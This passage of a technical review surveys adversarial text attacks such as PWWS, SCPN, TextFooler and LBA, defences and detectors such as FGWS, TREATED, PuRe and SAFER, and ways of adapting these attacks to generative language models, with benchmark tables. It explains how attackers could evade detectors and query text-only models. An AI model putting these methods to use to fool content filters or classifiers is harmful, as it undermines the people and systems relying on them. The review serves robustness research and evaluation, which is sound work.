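PWWS examples alone helped a lot in two cases and made little difference in the other three. The two small losses for RoBERTa could be due to chance, since changing only the random seed moved its accuracy on IMDB by up to 11 points. A difference of a few points between two defences therefore means little unless the researchers trained each model several times.

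Accuracy also doesn't measure how much an attack has to damage the text to succeed. After RoBERTa was trained on PWWS examples, PWWS fooled it about as often on IMDB reviews but had to replace 49% of the words, up from 37%.

### Do the gains carry over to other attacks?

Defences trained against one attack work fairly well against other attacks that make similar changes. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* describes an experiment on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The model was trained for one pass on clean texts and four on adversarial texts from either TextFooler, another synonym attack, or DeepWordBug, which misspells words. PWWS then generated new adversarial texts against each trained model.

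| Accuracy under PWWS | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 12.2% | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| Trained on DeepWordBug | 19.6% | 28.0% | 39.9% |
| Trained on TextFooler | 27.5% | 45.0% | 45.7% |

Training on TextFooler protected the model from PWWS about as well as from TextFooler itself. Training on misspellings helped less, even with up to 20 passes instead of five.

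Other results are less consistent. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) tests models on PWWS after training them on two other word-level attacks. Accuracy on PWWS's texts rose from 35.4% to 68.3% on a sentence-pair dataset and from 54.1% to 66.8% on IMDB, but fell from 67.7% to 50.5% on SST-2. These figures seem to come from a static evaluation. One model, trained only on adversarial texts, scored 45.8% on clean IMDB reviews and 80.3% on attacked ones. A fresh attack could not have raised that model's accuracy, because it only turns correct answers into wrong ones.

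Neither experiment included SCPN, so it remains unclear whether training on synonym swaps helps against changes in grammar.

### Detecting altered texts

Goyal and colleagues found that most work on defending language models uses some form of adversarial training. An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and try to detect altered inputs.

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, take advantage of PWWS's habit of replacing common words with rare ones. When it attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, a typical removed word was about 12 times as common in the training data as a typical substitute. Their detector, FGWS, works in three steps:

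1. It finds every word in the input that is rarer than a set threshold.
2. It replaces each of these with the most common of its synonyms and near neighbours in an embedding space, provided that this word is more common than the one in the text.
3. It submits the new text to the classifier and flags the input if the probability of the originally predicted class has fallen by more than a set amount, γ.

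For example, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa classified as negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet". RoBERTa then classified the review as positive with 99.9% confidence, so the probability of "negative" fell by about 56 points.

TREATED, a detector by Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2021), looks for disagreement between models instead of rare words. It splits the victim model's embedding layer into several parts to create reference models that share all the later layers. If their predictions for a text differ, TREATED flags it. This works well if the reference models usually agree on clean texts (with probability p) and seldom agree on altered ones (with probability q). When half of all inputs are altered, a text on which the models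 agree has a q / (p + q) chance of being altered.

For a CNN on IMDB, Zhu and colleagues measured p = 0.87 and q = 0.08, so this chance is about 9%. For RoBERTa, q was 0.50, and the chance rises to 36%. The table shows how well both detectors detected texts altered by PWWS. The F1 score combines the share of altered texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Detector | Victim and data | Altered texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | F1 |
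|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | RoBERTa, IMDB | 76.4% | 9.3% | 82.3 |
| FGWS | RoBERTa, SST-2 | 65.6% | 11.4% | 74.2 |
| TREATED | CNN, IMDB | 91.9% | 5% | 93.2 |
| TREATED | LSTM, SST-2 | 62.2% | 20.5% | 68.1 |
| TREATED | RoBERTa, IMDB | 69.4% | 14.5% | 75.5 |

Zhu and colleagues did not compare TREATED and FGWS under equal conditions, though they conclude that TREATED performs better. Their FGWS figures match those published by Mozes and colleagues, but their figures for an LSTM on SST-2 are the published figures for a CNN. Mozes and colleagues had also set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts, whereas TREATED flagged twice that share on SST-2. On RoBERTa, the strongest victim model, FGWS has the better published score.

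These tests contain as many altered texts as clean ones, which makes a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be where altered texts are rare. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 reviews on a website are altered. At its rates for RoBERTa on IMDB, FGWS would flag 76 of them and about 920 unaltered reviews, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) built *TCAB*, a much larger collection for training detectors, from 1.5 million successful attacks on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Their best detectors told altered texts from clean ones with an average accuracy of 91.7%, and identified which attack was used 66.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. They argue that this is useful because many attackers will just run a public toolkit. But the collection's twelve attack methods include neither PWWS nor SCPN, and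 they trained and tested the detectors on the same attack methods, so the results don't show how well a detector would recognise an attack it had never seen.

### Changing how the model represents text

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, propose a method, PuRe, that needs no adversarial examples. The last layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for each token (a word or word fragment), and these lists form the rows of a matrix X. PuRe finds the strongest direction that the rows share, v₁, and removes it:

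X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

The rest of the training is ordinary fine-tuning. Common words tend to align with this direction, and Wang and colleagues suggest that removing it makes the model less sensitive to the small changes attackers use. Removing the direction also discards some useful information, so accuracy on clean texts falls slightly.

Their paper also benchmarks ten defences. They applied each one to the same BERT model and attacked every text in each test set with TextAttack's versions of PWWS, TextFooler and TextBugger (which mixes misspellings with synonyms). The table shows accuracy under PWWS for some of these defences. In MRPC, the model decides whether two news sentences are paraphrases. Regularisation here means changing the training loss to discourage overconfidence.

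| Defence | Type | SST-2, clean | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.1% | 13.8% | 13.2% | 4.4% | 25.1% |
| PGD | Adversarial training on embeddings | 91.2% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 16.1% | 40.3% |
| TAVAT | Adversarial training on embeddings | 90.5% | 24.0% | 23.6% | 17.2% | 35.6% |
| DNE | Control of altered inputs | 86.7% | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.2% | 25.5% |
| SAFER | Certified | 91.8% | 14.1% | 17.4% | 4.8% | 33.6% |
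| Flooding-X | Regularisation | 91.8% | 12.6% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 26.7% |
| ALS | Regularisation | 91.3% | 22.2% | 21.2% | 9.1% | 28.1% |
| PuRe | Changed representation | 90.9% | 36.0% | 31.6% | 18.6% | 39.6% |

PuRe was the best defence against PWWS on four of the six datasets in the full comparison, but with it the model still misclassified nearly two thirds of the SST-2 texts under that attack. TextFooler reduced SST-2 accuracy further than PWWS did for every defence, to 30.4% with PuRe and 6.3% for the undefended model. Reporting only PWWS results would have made every defence look more robust on SST-2.

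Wang and colleagues say they used these three attacks because the attacks are well established and because TextAttack offered little support for newer ones. The second reason is weaker now because TextAttack added newer attacks in 2026.

Adding adversarial examples to the training data also brought diminishing returns. On SST-2, the benefit levelled off at about four or five times the original amount of data and never matched PuRe's.

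PuRe's advantage may not extend far beyond BERT and similar models. On Qwen2.5, a text-generating model from 2024 that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier, accuracy under PWWS was 16.9% with or without PuRe. Removing the three strongest directions raised this to 21.9%, and removing five raised it to 23.6% but lowered clean accuracy by almost 6 points.

### Proving a bound

A certified defence approaches the worst-case accuracy from below. It proves that no combination of synonyms from a fixed list can change the prediction for a given text. The share of texts that a model classifies correctly with such a proof is its certified accuracy, and

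certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

provided that the proof and the attack use the same synonyms.

One way to get such a proof is to calculate bounds. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a score for each word and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. In a three-word review, the first word and its synonyms score between 1.5 and 3, the second between −0.3 and 0.2, and the third between −1 and −0.5. The lowest possible total is 1.5 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, so the prediction is always "positive". If each word has four synonyms, this calculation covers all 125 versions of the review without running the classifier on any of them.

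In a neural network, the bounds have to be calculated through many layers, and they usually get looser at each one. The proof can then fail even for a text where no combination of synonyms would change the network's prediction.

SAFER instead classifies many copies of a text with randomly chosen synonyms, takes a vote, and derives a statistical guarantee from the winning margin. This requires running the model many times for each input, and Wang and colleagues consider the amount of computation that certified methods need a practical obstacle.

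SAFER hardly helped on SST-2 in one benchmark, where accuracy under PWWS was 14.1% with it and 13.8% without. This doesn't contradict SAFER's guarantee, which covers only the synonyms on its own list, because PWWS chose its substitutes from WordNet. The benchmark also doesn't report certified accuracy, so it tests SAFER only as an ordinary defence. The guarantee is useful if the list covers the words that real attackers would use, which a defender usually can't know in advance. It doesn't protect against SCPN, which rearranges the sentence.

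### When the attacker knows the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to get around it. Rerunning TextAttack's PWWS on a defended model isn't adaptive, because the attack receives the defended model's probabilities but keeps the same synonyms and search method.

FGWS has an obvious weakness, because an attacker could choose substitutes that are as common as the original words. Mozes and colleagues made a preliminary test of this restriction and found that the attacks became much less effective because they had fewer words to choose from, which is a point in favour of FGWS. But a stronger adaptive attack, which they did not try, would allow rare words and count a text as a success only if it changed the label and FGWS failed to flag it.

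An attack on PuRe needs a different adaptation. PuRe uses a randomised calculation to find the direction it removes, so the same text may get slightly different probabilities each time. PWWS ranks words by differences in probability, and this random variation could disturb the ranking. An adaptive attacker would submit each text several times and average the probabilities. If accuracy then fell sharply, part of the apparent robustness would have come from the random variation.

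The simplest way to defeat PWWS is to hide the model's probabilities and return only a label, because PWWS uses the probabilities to rank words. The model is as fragile as before, which an attack that needs only labels would reveal.

### Attacks that need only labels

Recent hard-label attacks can be more successful than score-based ones when queries are scarce. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents one that replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can. It then repeatedly proposes a different synonym for one of the changed words, favouring candidates that are fluent, are close to the original, and alter positions that have often appeared in earlier successes. It queries the victim model only about the candidates it accepts.

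Guo and colleagues gave every attack the same query limit. PWWS was not among them, but TextFooler was, and it also uses probabilities to rank words before replacing them. These are the results against BERT:

| Data | Query limit | LBA: success | LBA: words changed | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 73.2% | 14.9% |
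| AG's News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 16.1% | 6.3% |
| AG's News | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 55.9% | 14.4% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 40.3% | 3.1% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 75.0% | 5.4% |

LBA's high success rate comes from its random start. The four older hard-label attacks in the comparison started the same way and had identical success rates. LBA improves on them by changing fewer words. With 50 queries on MR, it changed 14.0% of the words, while the others changed between 21.6% and 31.0%.

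PWWS would probably do badly under the lower query limits, because it averaged 139 queries on MR reviews against an undefended BERT in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The gap between PWWS and LBA narrows with more queries. On IMDB, LBA reached a 93.3% success rate with at most 1,000 queries and changed 3.7% of the words. In the test by Maheshwary and colleagues, PWWS reached 97.5% with an average of 1,584 queries and changed 5.2%. The two studies used different synonyms and filters, so this is only a rough comparison.

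Guo and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for committing to replacements one at a time, as PWWS does. But LBA only revisits the positions that its random start changed, so it can also miss combinations of replacements. A failed LBA attack is therefore no more proof of robustness than a failed PWWS attack.

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) makes a direct comparison with PWWS under an equal limit of ten queries per text. PWWS succeeded on 0.0% of the texts in seven of the eight datasets and on 0.2% in the other. The limit almost guarantees this result, since PWWS needs far more than ten queries per text. SCPN would have been a more suitable baseline.

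Na and colleagues' own attack, Q-faker, makes no queries. It trains a substitute classifier on different data for the same task and uses that model's gradients to steer GPT-2, an early text-generating model. It succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of the texts in two datasets of sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two datasets of spam. Q-faker keeps the first half of each text and has GPT-2 write the rest, so it can change the content far more than a synonym swap does.

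### Why keep using old attacks?

PWWS takes little compute and makes no random choices, so anyone with the same model, texts and version of the code should get the same result. With a genetic algorithm or LBA, they would also need the researchers' random seed.

Researchers can also compare PWWS results across years, which lets them measure a new defence against old ones without repeating every experiment. For an undefended BERT on the SST-2 test set, Si and colleagues measured an accuracy of 14.8% under PWWS, and 19.2% for another training run. Wang and colleagues got 13.8% on the same task about five years later.

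Accuracies under attack can be compared across papers only if the implementations agree. For RoBERTa under PWWS on the same 1,821 SST-2 sentences, Mozes and colleagues report 57.4% accuracy, while Si and colleagues report between 25% and 32%. The variation between seeds is too small to explain this gap, so the two groups probably ran different versions of PWWS. A defence that raised accuracy from 30% to 50% would be a large improvement on Si and colleagues' baseline but would still fall below the one Mozes and colleagues report.

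An old attack is most informative when the defence fails. If PWWS breaks a defended model with valid texts, the claim of robustness is wrong, and the test takes under a second per text. If the model survives, the next step is to search the same synonyms more thoroughly, for instance with the Bayesian method of Lee and colleagues, and then to try a label-only attack and one designed to beat that particular defence.

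## What can the attacks say about language models that generate text?

PWWS and SCPN can both test a generative model on a classification task, although PWWS needs many more queries if the model returns only text. A translation, a summary or a free-text answer has no label to change, so a tester first has to decide what counts as an error. The evidence on such tasks comes mainly from related synonym and paraphrase attacks rather than from PWWS or SCPN.

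### What replaces the class probability

A generative model can classify a film review if the prompt asks whether the review is positive or negative and a program reads the label from the reply. PWWS also needs the probability of that label. If the model answers immediately with one word, the tester can calculate it from the probabilities of the possible next words:

P(positive | x) ≈ p("positive") / (p("positive") + p("negative"))

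For example, if the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, dividing 0.60 by the sum of the two gives "positive" a score of 0.80. PWWS can then run almost as before. Generative models usually break unfamiliar words into known fragments and have no unknown token, so the tester would have to measure saliency by deleting each word or replacing it with a neutral placeholder.

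Many commercial models don't return these probabilities. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) gives this as the reason researchers have come to regard score-based attacks on such models as unrealistic. The Gemma models in BODEGA avoid the problem because Przybyła and colleagues trained them as classifiers. Models that reason before answering cause another difficulty, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes its label. The label's probability is then close to 0 or 1, even if the model could easily have reasoned its way to the other label.

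The alternative is to run the model several times on the same text and use the share of replies that give the true label. This share is only an estimate. If the true share is p and the tester takes n samples, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10

for a true share of 0.7 and 20 samples. PWWS works with differences between two such estimates, which have a standard error of about 0.14. In the three-word review used earlier to explain PWWS, blanking out "film" lowered the probability by 0.05 and blanking out "really" lowered it by 0.10. Neither effect would stand out from the noise. For a true fall of 0.05 to be twice its standard error, the tester would need about 670 samples of each text.

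The noise also biases the choice of words, because PWWS keeps the largest fall that any synonym of a word produces. Even if none of a word's synonyms has any effect, the largest measured fall will average about 0.10 with four synonyms and about 0.19 with 20. PWWS would therefore tend to replace words that have many synonyms, whether or not those words affect the model's output.

Sampling also multiplies the number of model runs. PWWS averaged 132 queries per text on BODEGA's propaganda sentences and 1,584 on IMDB reviews. With 20 samples per query, that becomes 2,640 and about 31,700 runs per text. Setting the temperature (which controls how random the replies are) to zero removes the sampling error, but then the model gives the same label every time. The share is therefore always 0 or 1, so PWWS gets no more information than a hard-label attack would.

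### Asking the model how confident it is

Formento and colleagues get a graded signal from a model that returns only text by asking it to rate its own confidence. In the first query, they ask for several guesses at the label (20 for film reviews and news items). In the second, they ask how confident the model is in each guess, on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". The steps are worth 1 to 5 points, and a label's share of the total points is used in place of its probability. Suppose a model guesses "positive" five times with high confidence (4 points each) and "negative" once with low confidence (2 points). Ignoring small constants in the formula, "positive" gets 20 of the 22 points, or about 0.91.

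The attack by Formento and colleagues picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps a swap if it lowers this figure. They report that it succeeds more often and with fewer queries than SSPAttack, an earlier hard-label attack, against two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They set the temperature close to zero, so sampling error had little effect.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) comes closer to PWWS. It adapts TextFooler by deleting each word in turn and ranking the words by how far the model's stated confidence falls, which is nearly the same as PWWS's saliency. PWWS could also use stated confidence for its other measurement, the effect of each synonym. But stated confidence may not track how often the model would give the label. A swap could lower the model's stated confidence without making a wrong answer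 more likely, which would lead PWWS to replace the wrong words.

### SCPN and errors that happen by chance

SCPN needs only the model's label for each paraphrase, so it can be used on generative models unchanged. The tester puts each of the ten paraphrases into the prompt in turn and reads the ten answers.

Random replies affect how the tester should count successes. Suppose a model labels a review correctly 95% of the time, however the review is worded. The chance of at least one wrong answer to ten paraphrases is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The usual rule counts one wrong answer as a success, so SCPN would break about 40% of such reviews even though the paraphrasing has no effect. A fair test would also submit the original review ten times and compare the two error rates, or count a paraphrase as a success only if most of several replies to it are wrong.

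Generative models can also decline to answer. *PivotAttack* (2026) ran a hard-label word attack on models including Qwen and Gemma, and excluded texts that the models refused to process. This choice can change the success rate. If an attack on 100 texts changes 40 labels and causes 20 refusals, the success rate is 50% if refusals are excluded, 40% if they count as failures, and 60% if they count as successes. If a spam filter lets through whatever the model doesn't flag, a refusal might be as useful to the attacker as a wrong label.

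### When there is no label to flip

For models that generate text, a tester can define a successful attack according to the task. In translation, it can be one that lowers a quality score by a large enough amount. In question answering, it can be one that turns a right answer into a wrong one, and in summarization, one that changes a key fact such as a name or a number.

A model that generates text can change its output under attack without making a mistake. The review "a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy" might become "une comédie romantique intelligente, douce et espiègle" in French. If an attack replaces "playful" with "naughty", a correct translation should end in "coquine" instead of "espiègle". This translation matches only six of the seven words in the original reference, so its word-overlap score falls even though it is correct. A valid attack leaves a classifier's correct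 label unchanged but often changes the correct translation. The tester would need a new reference for each altered text, or a judge who reads the altered text and its translation together.

PWWS could use a quality score in place of the class probability, but its formula is sensitive to the score's scale. Two class probabilities can differ by at most 1, which keeps one word's softmax weight within 2.72 times another's. BLEU, a common measure of overlap with a reference translation, often runs from 0 to 100. If blanking out one word lowers BLEU by 10 points more than blanking out another, the first word's weight is about 22,000 (e^10) times the second's. Saliency would then almost entirely determine the order in which words are replaced. Dividing the score by 100 reduces the ratio to about 1.11. The tester also has to choose how far the score must fall before the search stops, since there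 is no label change to end it.

SCPN suits question answering best, because a reworded question should have the same answer. In translation, changing the structure of the source sentence can rightly change the structure of the output, but word-overlap scores penalise this. In summarisation, OpenAttack's version of SCPN would cut an article to 40 words or fewer, so the model couldn't summarise the rest.

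Testers of question answering also need to measure consistency separately from accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong date for all ten wordings of a question is perfectly consistent, and it would be less consistent but more accurate if it gave the right date for one of them.

### Tests on translation, questions and articles

PromptRobust alters the instruction but not the text to be translated or the question to be answered, so the correct output stays the same as long as the instruction still asks for the same task. Its word-level attacks are TextFooler and BERT-Attack. It has no syntax attack like SCPN, but one test uses instructions written in six other languages and translated into English, which gives them unusual wording. The table shows how much each change lowered the models' scores, as a share of the original score.

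| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Translated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD V2) | 25% | 31% | 8% |
| Translation of talks (IWSLT) | 27% | 12% | 18% |
| Translation of UN documents | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 49% | 42% | 23% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 35% | 34% | 28% |
| Average over all 13 datasets | 31% | 33% | 22% |

The introduction to *PromptRobust* gives an average fall of 39% for word-level attacks, which is higher than either average in its own table.

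Scores seem to fall less on translation and reading comprehension than on sentiment analysis, but this is at least partly because the tasks weren't all tested on the same models. Vicuna and Llama 2, the two most fragile models, have no results on the free-text tasks, so they raise the average drop only for classification. ChatGPT has results for every task, and its scores fell by an average of 17% both on the eight classification datasets and on the three for translation and reading comprehension.

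GPT-4's scores fell by only 8% on average, but *PromptRobust* tested it with altered instructions that the attacks had found against ChatGPT. Attacking GPT-4 directly was too expensive, because a single altered instruction has to work across a whole dataset and finding one took about 100 passes through the data. This static evaluation may therefore understate how fragile GPT-4 was. Even so, GPT-4's score on SQuAD V2 fell by 27%, more than ChatGPT's 22%. All these models are from 2023 or earlier.

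Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average fall from about 33% to 21%. For the UN translations, when the instruction simply described the task, the fall shrank from 17% to 4%. The examples may help because they show the model what to do even if the instruction is garbled.

More recent work also alters the text the model has to process. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) changes the source articles given to fine-tuned language models, using typing errors and deletions, synonym swaps, and rewrites by a paraphrasing model. It treats paraphrasing as a harder test than typing errors or synonyms because a paraphrase can change grammar and word choice together. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) takes synonyms from WordNet, as PWWS does, and uses them to replace words in 300 Wikipedia passages at a chosen rate. It tests four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5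 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so its results provide little evidence about current systems.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) reviews studies in which rewording a question without changing the fact it asked for made models' answers worse or inconsistent. It objects that these studies choose paraphrases for their variety or their similarity to the original, and don't search for the wordings most likely to expose an error. This criticism also applies to SCPN, but not to PWWS.

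### SCPN's part in AdvGLUE

Researchers can also test a generative model on saved adversarial texts, which requires only one query per text and no probabilities. A well-known example is AdvGLUE, a benchmark from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang et al., 2021). It covers sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), and three tasks about whether one text supports or answers another (MNLI, RTE and QNLI).

Wang and colleagues generated some of the texts with SCPN, using the original authors' trained networks and the ten most frequent templates. They attacked three models based on BERT and RoBERTa, then selected examples with the automatic filters and human checks described earlier. The table shows the average success rate before this selection and the rate when only the surviving examples count.

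| Task | SCPN: before | SCPN: after | TextFooler: before | TextFooler: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 65.4% | 6.9% | 95.4% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 87.7% | 6.8% | 61.5% | 1.6% |
| RTE | 88.5% | 8.3% | 75.7% | 8.1% |
| QNLI | 67.4% | 3.9% | 67.0% | 2.9% |
| QQP | 44.4% | 1.5% | 48.6% | 1.7% |

After the selection, SCPN did about as well as TextFooler, and clearly better on MNLI. This is surprising because SCPN's paraphrases often lose part of the meaning, but the two attacks were filtered differently. TextFooler could change at most 15% of the words, while the selection for SCPN kept the paraphrases most similar to the original.

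SCPN is one of the test's three syntax attacks, which together produced only 672 of its 4,978 texts (13.5%). Word-level attacks produced about half of the texts, but PWWS was not among those used.

Some invalid examples seem to have passed the selection. In one syntax example, "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" became "You can learn MMA at 24?" The other question in the pair is about learning it at 24, so the two now mean the same thing. The official answer is still "not equivalent," so a model that correctly judges them equivalent is marked wrong.

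The first results, from 2021, were far below the same models' scores on the unaltered tasks:

| Model | Unaltered tasks | AdvGLUE | TextFooler's texts | Syntax texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8% | 33.7% | 42.0% | 44.9% |
| ELECTRA | 93.2% | 41.7% | 43.1% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa | 91.4% | 50.2% | 56.5% | 50.5% |
| T5 | 90.4% | 56.8% | 60.0% | 50.5% |
| ALBERT | 91.9% | 59.2% | 66.7% | 63.8% |
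| DeBERTa | 92.7% | 60.9% | 65.1% | 57.4% |

ELECTRA had the best score on the unaltered tasks and the second worst on AdvGLUE. T5, which writes its label as text, scored 9.5 points lower on the syntax texts than on TextFooler's, the largest such gap in the table. BERT's low score is probably partly due to the method, since the word-level and syntax examples, about 65% of the test, had to fool a BERT model.

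### Models from 2025 and 2026

The best recent scores on AdvGLUE are about 25 points higher than DeBERTa's. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested over 120 language models on a large set of safety and robustness benchmarks. They gave each model every prompt once, at a temperature of zero for these tests. Their tables use "GPT-5" for GPT-5 mini and "Claude-4.5" for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the table below gives the versions they ran.

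It also includes AdvGLUE++, a later and much larger set of 38,054 texts. According to *Decomposed Trust* (2025), the attacks used to create it include TextFooler, TextBugger and SememePSO, which are all word-level. The last two columns cover film reviews whose style was changed, but not to fool a model. One column is for reviews with single words swapped for Shakespearean ones, and the other is an average over whole-sentence rewrites in four styles, such as that of a tweet or the Bible.

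| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | Word swaps | Sentence rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 68.9% | 95.6% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2% | 60.5% | 93.6% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2% | 64.0% | 92.3% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.9% | 61.7% | 90.3% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8% | 57.6% | 90.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1% | 51.1% | 91.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.1% | 90.1% | 85.8% |

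Gemma 4 31B, an open model, came second to Gemini on AdvGLUE with 83.3%.

There may be little room left for improvement on AdvGLUE. Wang and colleagues found that a single annotator's labels matched the majority's 88% of the time on average, only 3 points above Gemini 3 Flash's score. The comparison is rough because the annotators did not label every kind of text in the benchmark.

The scores from 2021 and 2026 aren't directly comparable either. Deniz and colleagues used 576 texts, which matches the size of the public development set with one of the two halves of MNLI, whereas the 2021 scores come from a hidden test set. Newer models may have seen the public texts in training, which would raise their scores. With so few texts, a gap of two or three points between models could also be due to chance. Other differences could favour the 2021 models, which had trained on thousands of labelled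 examples from each task. A general model may draw the line between "implies" and "neither" in a different place from the dataset.

Each model's score on unaltered texts would help separate such disagreements from real fragility. Deniz and colleagues don't report these scores, and they describe AdvGLUE as the clean condition, although its texts are adversarial too.

The AdvGLUE++ results are harder to believe. Gemini 3 Flash got 90.1% on AdvGLUE's version of RTE but only 52.8% on AdvGLUE++'s version, where Claude Haiku 4.5 got 45.7%. RTE has two labels, so guessing would get about 50%. The original labels are probably no longer correct for many of the altered texts.

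The film reviews show more clearly how the models handle ordinary rewording. The models in the table classified at least 90% of the reviews correctly after word swaps and at least 85% on average after sentence rewrites. On AdvGLUE's film reviews, the same models scored between 63.5% and 85.1%. Most of AdvGLUE's reviews had to fool BERT and RoBERTa to be included in 2021, and they still seem harder for much newer models than rewording in general, though ambiguous examples may account for some of the difference. Sentence rewrites lowered accuracy more than word swaps for every model in the table, which is a reason to test with something like SCPN as well as synonym attacks.

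Deniz and colleagues also report a "robustness collapse" in small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.9% on the two adversarial benchmarks, compared with 2.6% for the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They argue that this kind of training makes a model's predictions too sharp, so small changes to the input flip them. But random guessing would score over 40%, and the imitating model averaged only 10% on the reworded film reviews. It probably often failed to give a label in the expected form, perhaps because its reasoning ran past the limit of 2,048 tokens. If so, the collapse reflects a failure to answer more than a weakness to adversarial texts.

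The study reports AdvGLUE results by task, not by type of attack, so it doesn't show how any of these models handles SCPN's paraphrases. Its last tests of closed models date from December 2025 and mostly cover the smaller, cheaper versions, so it has no scores for the full GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, or for any closed model released in 2026.
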